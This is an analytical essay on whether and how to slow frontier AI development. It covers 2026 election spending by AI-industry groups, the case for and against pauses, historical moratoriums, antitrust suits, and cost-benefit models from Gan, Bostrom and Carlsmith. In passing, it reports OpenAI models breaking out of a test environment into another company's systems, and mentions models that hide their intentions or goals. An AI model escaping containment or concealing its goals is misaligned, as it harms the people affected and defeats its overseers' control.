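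Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, and was running for Congress. The attack helped him at first. He was far from the front of a crowded field until the industry singled him out, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). But he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a rival group funded by Anthropic and others who want stricter rules, had spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that the side with more money wins.

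In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided at the time of the report, compared with ten of Public First's 17. The 85% success rate is weak evidence of influence, since many of the 41 held safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The most surprising loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two industry-backed committees had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

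Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so AI may not have decided many of these races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates who campaigned against data centres and the AI industry, but voters had other reasons to punish Republicans. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, but HR NEWS found that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. People probably give AI more weight when a pollster asks about it directly than when they compare it with prices or healthcare.

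The results make the industry's threat to punish its critics less frightening. The industry also didn't get much loyalty for its money. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. However, a group that wants to block laws needs far fewer allies than one that wants to pass them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

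Brockman and his wife gave $25 million and had planned to give the same again, but cancelled in September, before the election. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he told OpenAI's staff that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". NDTV Profit attributes the decision to massive pushback from employees after the Bores race. Brockman told The Wall Street Journal that he believed safety and innovation go together, but that people had come to see Leading the Future as opposed to safety, "rightly or wrongly".

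He did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, said the cancellation proved that their pressure was working, but Brockman's explanation suggests that his staff were the reason. Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the elections, and called this an adjustment. Employees who favour caution may therefore have more power over the opposition's budget than outside campaigners do.

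### Do calls for a pause hurt modest rules?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that people who fear a catastrophe should oppose campaigns for a pause even if they are right about the danger. He wrote it after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction.

Leicht expects moratorium bills to fail because they appeal to populists on the left and right, but need support from moderates to become law. Meanwhile, moderates who want to look friendly to business can denounce the moratorium. He worries more about what would happen if a bill passed. Its supporters would include people worried about jobs, the environment and inequality, all of whom have larger lobbies than people worried about extinction. The provisions that matter most for safety, such as limits on development inside the companies, would be dropped first.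 Politicians could pass a domestic moratorium before an election, whereas an enforceable treaty would take years. America would then stop while chips, money and talent moved elsewhere, perhaps to undemocratic countries.

This is also why Leicht rejects the comparison with climate policy. A climate campaigner who asks for a lot and gets a little has still reduced emissions, but he thinks half of a global pause is worse than none. He would start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing, and only then regulate whatever problems the auditors find.

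Supporters of a pause reply that radical demands make moderate ones acceptable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. A peaceful campaign for a pause is radical only in its agenda, so these experiments give little reason to expect that it will help moderates. The results aren't a good reason to use extreme tactics either, because in earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, such tactics reduced support for the movement that used them.

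At least once in AI, critics have used a radical proposal against a milder one. Days after the open letter of March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, proposed an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by government airstrikes on data centres. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* opened by describing the letter and the airstrikes together, and concluded that what needed a pause was "dystopian AI thinking". But it also raised other objections to the letter, including competition with China and delays to medicine, so it would probably have opposed the letter even without Yudkowsky's proposal.

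Leicht argues that the radical flank effect can't work here because there are no moderates who share the campaigners' goal. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the data centre bill within hours of its introduction. This part of his argument has since weakened. By September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies supported pacing, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, had called for a negotiated freeze with China. Both positions are milder versions of what the pause campaigns want. But the campaigns may not have made them possible, since the executives cited accidents and the speed of progress.

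Leicht's warning about a bad compromise has held up better. Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, which suggests that voters care more about what AI companies build near them than about how those companies train their models. One way to test the rest of the argument would be to track how legislators who denounce a moratorium vote on transparency and audits. If they vote for these measures, denouncing the moratorium probably made those votes politically safer. If they vote against them, Leicht is right that the moratorium mainly gave them an easy way to look balanced.

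### Threats and violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, where the judge set a date for the preliminary hearing.

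The suspect had written essays about AI causing human extinction, as The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports. He had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at the same house. *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* (Thubron) reports two arrests but no motive, so this incident shouldn't count as evidence about AI campaigns. Other threats clearly concerned AI companies. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby in April to warn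 that someone was going to kill one of its executives. Another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children, but he accused the company of theft, a complaint that has little to do with extinction.

PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home, banned the suspect and said he had never been one of its activists. It also argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard. Stop AI, which protests outside OpenAI's headquarters, condemned the violence too, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. Altman wrote that the fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026).

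There have been too few incidents to tell whether organised campaigns make violence more or less likely. PauseAI's argument is plausible, but so is the opposite one, that constant talk of extinction persuades an unstable person that anything is permissible. Campaigners can reduce that risk with little effort by moderating their forums and reporting credible threats. So far, the attacks don't seem to have turned the public against slowing AI, since most Americans still favoured a slowdown in the autumn.

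### Why some moratoriums end and others don't

Efforts to slow AI can also succeed but leave restrictions in place for too long. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, one participant sorted past moratoriums on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. That is a personal judgment, but the historical cases give some idea of what makes a restriction last.

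In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, in Asilomar, California, about 140 scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The moratorium ended quickly because the scientists who had stopped wanted to start again, had planned a meeting to discuss it and could test whether their precautions worked.

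The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments one by one. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

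Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium became a full phase-out. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her plan to extend the lives of the country's reactors and took the oldest ones off the grid. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. But Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima, and an earlier government had already passed a phase-out in 2002, so the moratorium gave an existing majority the chance to act. Restrictions can also last without a formal ban. American companies are still allowed to build nuclear plants, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

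AI resembles each of these cases in some way. As with recombinant DNA, the people who would have to stop are eager to resume, and they have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did. As in Germany, many voters dislike the technology for their own reasons and might want to keep a temporary ban. But AI has no equivalent of a weakened bacterium, a precaution that researchers can test and trust. If a law requires companies to prove that a model is safe, and the main fear is a model that hides its intentions, companies may never meet the requirement. An overhang makes it even harder to decide to lift restrictions, because a government that fears a sudden leap in capabilities may keep postponing that decision.

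But this argument also includes the prediction that any country that broke a ban would become enormously rich, so only something like a world government could keep the ban going. If that is right, a permanent ban is unlikely unless such a government comes first. A more realistic danger is that a restriction lasts in careful countries while others ignore it, which would combine the harms of a long ban with those of losing the lead.

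### How much control a long ban would need

Officials could enforce a short pause by watching chip factories and a limited number of large data centres, but enforcement gets harder as computing becomes cheaper. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, and the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, as it has since 1945, chips would return to their old price within seven to ten years. Better training methods would offset the higher price sooner. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If the same were true of advanced AI, the two trends together would bring the cost of training an equally capable model back to its old level in about two years.

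Eventually, enforcement would have to reach small laboratories and private computers, and perhaps the publication of research. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones so that nobody can secretly build a weapon of mass destruction. Political habits formed under such a system might outlast the ban, just as East and West Germans still voted differently decades after reunification.

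This is a strong objection to banning AI indefinitely, but it hardly applies to six months of inspections at data centres. The two-year figure also assumes that researchers keep improving their methods at the usual rate, but a ban on large experiments would probably slow them down. Officials need more powers the longer a restriction lasts, so legislators can limit those powers by requiring a new vote before inspectors may enter smaller sites.

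### Military exemptions

Governments rarely apply such limits to their own armed forces. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a pause had the same exemption, a company could keep training its strongest models under a defence contract, and fewer outsiders could check its work. A company that refused might lose the contract. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that in 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Department of Defense shortly after Anthropic had raised safety concerns and lost its own.

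The history of nuclear testing shows that a restriction with an exemption can reduce an activity's harms without stopping it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963, the three countries agreed to a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty exempted underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The arms race continued, but the treaty achieved one of its main purposes, since far less radioactive fallout reached the public.

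An exemption for military AI could work similarly if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from criminals. It would achieve much less if training the models is itself dangerous, since a military laboratory can also lose control of an AI. But a ban without an exemption may never pass, and military sites may be better protected against theft. A compromise would let the armed forces use existing models but apply the limit on new training to everyone.

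### Whether a freeze protects the leaders

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would make the largest ones' dominance permanent. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, says that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the best model will dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* also quotes Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, particularly objects to a slowdown that the leading companies arrange in private.

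Whether they are right depends on which work stops. If every company stops all training, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind. If the limit applies only to models stronger than today's best, the institute can keep working and might catch up within six months. The leaders would then lose their main advantage but still have more customers, more chips and better-known products. Rules that apply to everyone can also favour large companies by requiring lawyers and auditors that small ones can't afford, which is why SB 1047 covered only very expensive models.

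Smaller firms also have interests of their own. Perplexity told NPR to be sceptical of companies that ask for rules protecting their position, but Perplexity had itself given $100,000 to Leading the Future's network, according to HR NEWS. Trump, who opposes the proposal, gave a reason to doubt that the industry's leaders expect to profit from it. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

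On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

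Earlier cases support that claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. A good motive is therefore unlikely to make an agreement to slow down legal. But the plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. In 2007, the same court ruled that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough to show this, and four executives who support an idea in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The pauses that followed are also weak evidence of an agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different reasons.

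The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains. Their complaint therefore doesn't cover the hypothetical case of one company pausing alone. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for a waiver before they begin safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about outside evaluators, since each company can invite them separately, but an agreement among companies to limit training speed is much closer to what the law forbids.

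The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit may make company lawyers more cautious about letting executives discuss a joint pause. Any company that slowed down would then have to do so alone, which gives its rivals the least reason to follow.

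## Weighing the harms against the benefits

A long list of possible harms isn't enough to show that slowing down is a mistake, because each harm may not happen, and six extra months of safety work may outweigh all of them together. To compare the harms with the benefits, an evaluator has to express both in the same unit. For people who mainly fear losing control of AI, the obvious unit is the probability of catastrophe.

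### The six-month pause in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the pause. The leading company then stops training for six months, and its rivals respond in one of three ways:

| Response | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals also pause | 0.3 | 7% | 2.1 points |
| Rivals continue without overtaking | 0.4 | 9% | 3.6 points |
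| A less careful rival takes the lead | 0.3 | 13% | 3.9 points |
| Expected risk | | | 9.6% |

The pause lowers the expected risk from 10% to 9.6%, although there is a 30% chance that it makes things worse.

The next step is to see how far an estimate, such as the chance that a less careful rival gets ahead, can move before the answer changes. If the chances of the other two responses stay in their present ratio of three to four, their average risk is 8.14%, against 13% if the careless rival leads, so the pause stops helping once the chance of being overtaken passes 38%. The pause could also damage trust if it looks like a false alarm, making a later, more important slowdown less likely. If the evaluator puts this harm at 0.3 percentage points of risk, the expected risk rises to 9.9%, and the limit on the chance of being overtaken falls to 32%, barely above the assumed 30%.

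The second row is the most optimistic. The closest rival in the invented case is only three months behind, so it would have to halve its speed to avoid overtaking within six months. If all the rivals who don't pause keep their speed and are less careful, the whole 0.4 moves to the third row and the expected risk becomes 11.2%. But if the company that overtakes is as careful as the one that paused, losing the lead does much less harm. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how fast and how careful the closest rival is.

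The result depends just as much on what the safety researchers achieve. If they accomplish half as much as assumed, the first two risks become 8.5% and 9.5%, and the expected risk is 10.25%. The pause then does harm even if it doesn't reduce trust.

The sum leaves out several things. A company that sees a careless rival closing in can resume training, which makes the outcome in the third row less likely but cuts the safety work short and may break a promise. The harms also depend on each other, since a company that paused and lost its lead would probably lose more trust than one whose rivals joined in. Faster progress after the pause counts only if the evaluator has included it in the three risks. The sum also covers only catastrophe, so it omits recessions, authoritarian governments having the best AI, and delays to medical advances.

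A gain of 0.4 points is also much smaller than the uncertainty in each estimate, so it isn't a good reason to approve a pause. The calculation is more useful for identifying the estimates that the decision depends on, which here are the behaviour of rivals (covered in earlier sections) and the value of extra time for safety research.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that alignment research would stall during a pause. She sees alignment as a feedback process in which researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause then would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well, so they would have had little left to correct.

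Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm, because misleading ideas took hold and nobody could test them. She expected a pause to bring back these conditions. She also considers alignment and capabilities almost inseparable, which would make it impossible to stop one while the other thrives.

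The years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to a pause in 2026, because researchers would still have models that can write software and run experiments. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, found methods on small models that also worked on larger ones. So researchers can still learn from existing models. But Belrose makes a fair point that some failures appear only in stronger models. Nobody studying GPT-4 in 2023 could have watched it break out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A pause in 2023 would have postponed both this danger and the chance to learn from it.

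Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stronger models help alignment research, because researchers can study them and use them to do research. But they argue that racing leaves less time and labour for safety. Suppose racing doubles the speed of AI development. Companies then replace each generation of models twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. When AI reaches any given level of capability, researchers have made less progress on safety than they would have without racing. Competition also encourages companies to assign most of their people and AI systems to capabilities work.

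They add that much safety research is useful only to someone who can stop development. They adapt a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the capabilities of a company's AI stay below the level the company knows how to handle. Researchers can test models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals to find out when the company is about to exceed that level, but this knowledge is of little use if competition prevents the company from stopping.

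Political processes take time too, as technical research does. Legislatures have to deliberate, and the United States and China would need a political agreement to keep the loser of a race from starting a preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that better AI can speed up such processes much. Belrose's objection doesn't apply to this part of the benefit, because governments don't need a stronger model to write laws.

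The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Belrose objects to stopping at one level of capability, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare moving quickly and slowly through the same levels. Someone could agree with both and conclude that developers should slow down without stopping. The argument about racing also depends on the assumption that faster development doesn't bring proportionally more money and staff for safety, which may be wrong for a company whose revenue grows quickly.

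Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon researchers run out of useful things to learn from one generation of models. If that takes several years, Belrose's problem hardly affects a six-month pause, but if it takes a few weeks, they waste most of the pause. A company could get some idea beforehand by asking its safety teams which experiments on current models they would run with more staff and compute. A long list of specific experiments would be a better sign than a general wish for more time.

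### How productive safety research needs to be

In his paper on risk ceilings and deadlines, Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to ensure both that the monthly hazard from AI never exceeds a limit and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that rivals don't catch up. The hazard limit is 0.0492 a month in total, or about 1.6% for each of three frontier companies.

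The scenario is the one from the section on catch-up, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% probability of catastrophe. The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety research, having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it 5.84 times.
2. Gan assumes that a month of safety research with 5% of a company's compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. With all of the compute, researchers learn only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of compute. One halving then takes 2.94 months.
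3. All the halvings together take about 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because in that calculation, all the compute goes to safety for 30 months and none is left for building better models. Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. Companies use all their compute for safety research for the first year, then develop AI at the usual pace, a year late. By then, as in the section on catch-up, this development takes only an eighth of their compute, and the rest still goes to safety.

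At a safety research productivity of 0.69, this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. A private company probably wouldn't survive that. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder policy is also enough to keep both promises. It starts with 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

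The 0.57 is a fraction of Gan's assumed productivity for safety research, which is a guess. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan chose the productivity so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, because the AI Futures Project had judged that a regime of outside safety assessments could reduce it that much. In the invented example, the fall from 10% to 7% when everyone pauses amounts to about 6% a month, somewhat less than Gan's 8.3%. Both figures are guesses, so their rough agreement is not evidence for either.

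The calculation also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models still protects people from strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capabilities grow, Gan's year of safety research followed by normal development works only if safety research is more productive than assumed.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. The probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. A year-long pause at the start does better in the same circumstances, but only because of the catch-up effect described earlier.

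Productivity also affects the best time to pause. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay is worth the hazard that new knowledge removes from the rest of development, minus the hazard of the current model during the wait. At the usual level of safety research, a month's delay at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, but from just before month 16, a delay raises it, because the current model is dangerous by then and less development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

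Belrose's argument is a reason to wait until there are better models to study. Gan tests a version of this in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. If all knowledge still carries over to later models, it is best to start a 12-month pause immediately. If half of it is lost over the period, the best time to start is month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. The threefold rise in productivity is another assumption, and a steeper rise would strengthen the case for waiting.

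### What waiting costs

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. It can make sense for a patient in this position to wait for a better surgeon, but only for a limited time.

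Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold has little bearing on a pause, because someone who pauses still intends to launch later.

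The choice of when to launch is more relevant. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch, here 1 in 40 a year, and at a rate *m*₁ of 1 in 1,400 afterwards. Suppose that safety work lowers the risk of the launch at a steady rate *r*. Waiting pays as long as it removes more risk than it costs in lives, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

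- If it falls by half each year, wait almost four years, until the risk is 3.4%.
- If it falls by 10% a year, wait just over nine years, until it is 19%.
- If it falls by 1% a year, launch at once, because waiting would cost more lives than it saves.

An earlier launch is therefore better when safety progress is either fast or slow. The longest waits make sense in between, when progress takes years but is still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Waiting longer also makes sense for people who care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their lives.

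Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, so Bostrom also divides development into phases. Before developers have a system capable of superintelligence, researchers make moderate progress on weaker ones. Once the system exists, they can study it directly and use it in their research, so progress is very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about another year. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems. In many of the scenarios he considers, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years immediately after the system becomes available. Sometimes it is also best to speed up development beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

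He prefers to let test results, rather than a fixed date, determine the length of the pause. In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

Bostrom's late pause seems to contradict Gan's finding that early months are worth the most, largely because they disagree about when the danger arises. For Bostrom, the main risk comes at launch, so a finished system does little harm while researchers are still studying it. In Gan's scenario, a dangerous model adds risk every month it exists. OpenAI's breach in July 2026 began inside a test environment, which suggests that a powerful model can do damage before its release. Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous around the time of the pause, and that this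 would be a reason to keep the pause short. A late pause is therefore much more attractive for a company that can contain its models.

### Whose lives count

The main objection to Bostrom's model is that it counts only people who already exist. Under the model, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive, who would all have died eventually anyway, and the loss of later generations doesn't count. Many people alive today would also reject this way of counting, since they want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue.

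Bostrom deliberately limits the paper to existing people and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later. This choice matters a great deal. In 2003, he argued that if possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission". He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He points out that delay has a downside even if future people count, because humanity also faces risks from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which safe superintelligence might reduce.

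He therefore estimates how much a delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He assumes that other threats to humanity's survival add a risk of 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

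Applying these figures to the invented six-month pause shows how much depends on whose lives count. By the earlier figures, the frontier falls six months behind the baseline if the rivals pause or drop to half speed, and three months if one keeps its speed and overtakes, so the average delay is 5.1 months. The table compares its cost with the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points:

| What delay costs | Rate a year | Cost of 5.1 months | Worth it for a gain of 0.4? | For 0.1, after the cost to trust? |
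|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 1.06 | No | No |
| Deaths at the present rate | 0.75% | 0.32 | Barely | No |
| Risk to humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows count only people alive today. They differ because Bostrom uses a constant death rate derived from 40 years of remaining life instead of the present rate. The present rate is more suitable for a delay of a few months because most people alive today are decades from death. All three rows overstate the harm of delay because they assume that advanced AI would end these dangers immediately, when new treatments would first need trials and factories. Bostrom notes that if people expected effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence, they could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch.

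These arguments don't justify waiting until AI is certain to be safe. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who consider a pause worthwhile even if the risk from AI is 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. If the total risk is 1%, a year of delay can't lower it by more than one percentage point, and the harm from delay soon exceeds the benefit. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore estimate both the size of the risk and how quickly it will fall.

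### When restraint does more harm than good

Carlsmith believes that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years, but he has doubts about the slowdowns the real world might get. He describes how these could do more harm than good, while assuming that the danger of losing control of AI is real.

He worries most about concentrated power. Within a country, a regulator that builds no AI itself can decide whether an AI company may proceed, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Companies show the regulator their secrets and continue to compete. This arrangement does not work between the United States and China. To judge whether a country's next model was safe, an international body would have to examine that country's most sensitive methods, and each country would expect the other's nationals on the staff to leak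 them. Leaked methods would also help any secret projects, which would shorten how long the agreement could last.

The countries could solve this by sharing everything and merging their work into a single project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either would concentrate enormous power. Countries could avoid the problem by banning all further development, but then nobody could approve a model that had become safe. Carlsmith also notes that an unrestrained race can concentrate power, so a slowdown might help if governments used the time to strengthen checks and balances.

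His second worry, covered in the section on rival countries, is that authoritarian states could take the lead and keep it permanently. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that this trade-off exists. An evaluator who considers permanent authoritarian rule nearly as bad as extinction should include it in the sum at the start of this section, and should raise the risk in the third row when the rival that takes the lead is an authoritarian state.

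Carlsmith also lists political backlash and an overhang, which earlier sections covered. A pause by one company can cause either of these harms, while concentrated power is mainly a danger of international restraint.

The harms also depend on how long a restriction lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but verifying limits on research is much harder than counting chips. He concludes that governments might hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years but would struggle to do so for decades. He also thinks those first years would be the most valuable for alignment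 research.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that the other side will race regardless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If a country that rushes always beats one that doesn't, and yours would also win if both rushed, then a government concerned only with extinction should hold back whenever the chance that its competitor will do the same is more than 20%. A government that also cares who runs the world afterwards would want a higher chance before holding back. But a competitor that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever your country does.

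He supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, but accepts that the available options for restraint could be worse than proceeding, even if proceeding leaves considerable risk from misaligned AI. He also rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for a slowdown.

### Whether slowing down faces a stricter test

Grace argues that people worried about AI are more ambitious about technical projects than about slowing AI down. For years, many of them worked on building a superintelligent AI that would reliably do what humans want, putting in enormous effort despite enormous obstacles. But when somebody suggested persuading people not to build dangerous AI yet, they said that coordination is hard and stopped thinking about the idea. Grace thinks it is far from obvious that coordination is the harder problem.

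She suspects that the habit of treating limited success as no success is partly responsible. People count a temporary pause as no pause at all, and call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. The same people might welcome a technical method that made catastrophe slightly less likely. This way of thinking would miss that the pause in the invented example lowers the expected risk even though it fails 30% of the time.

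Grace also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Regulators have also deliberately held back valuable research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

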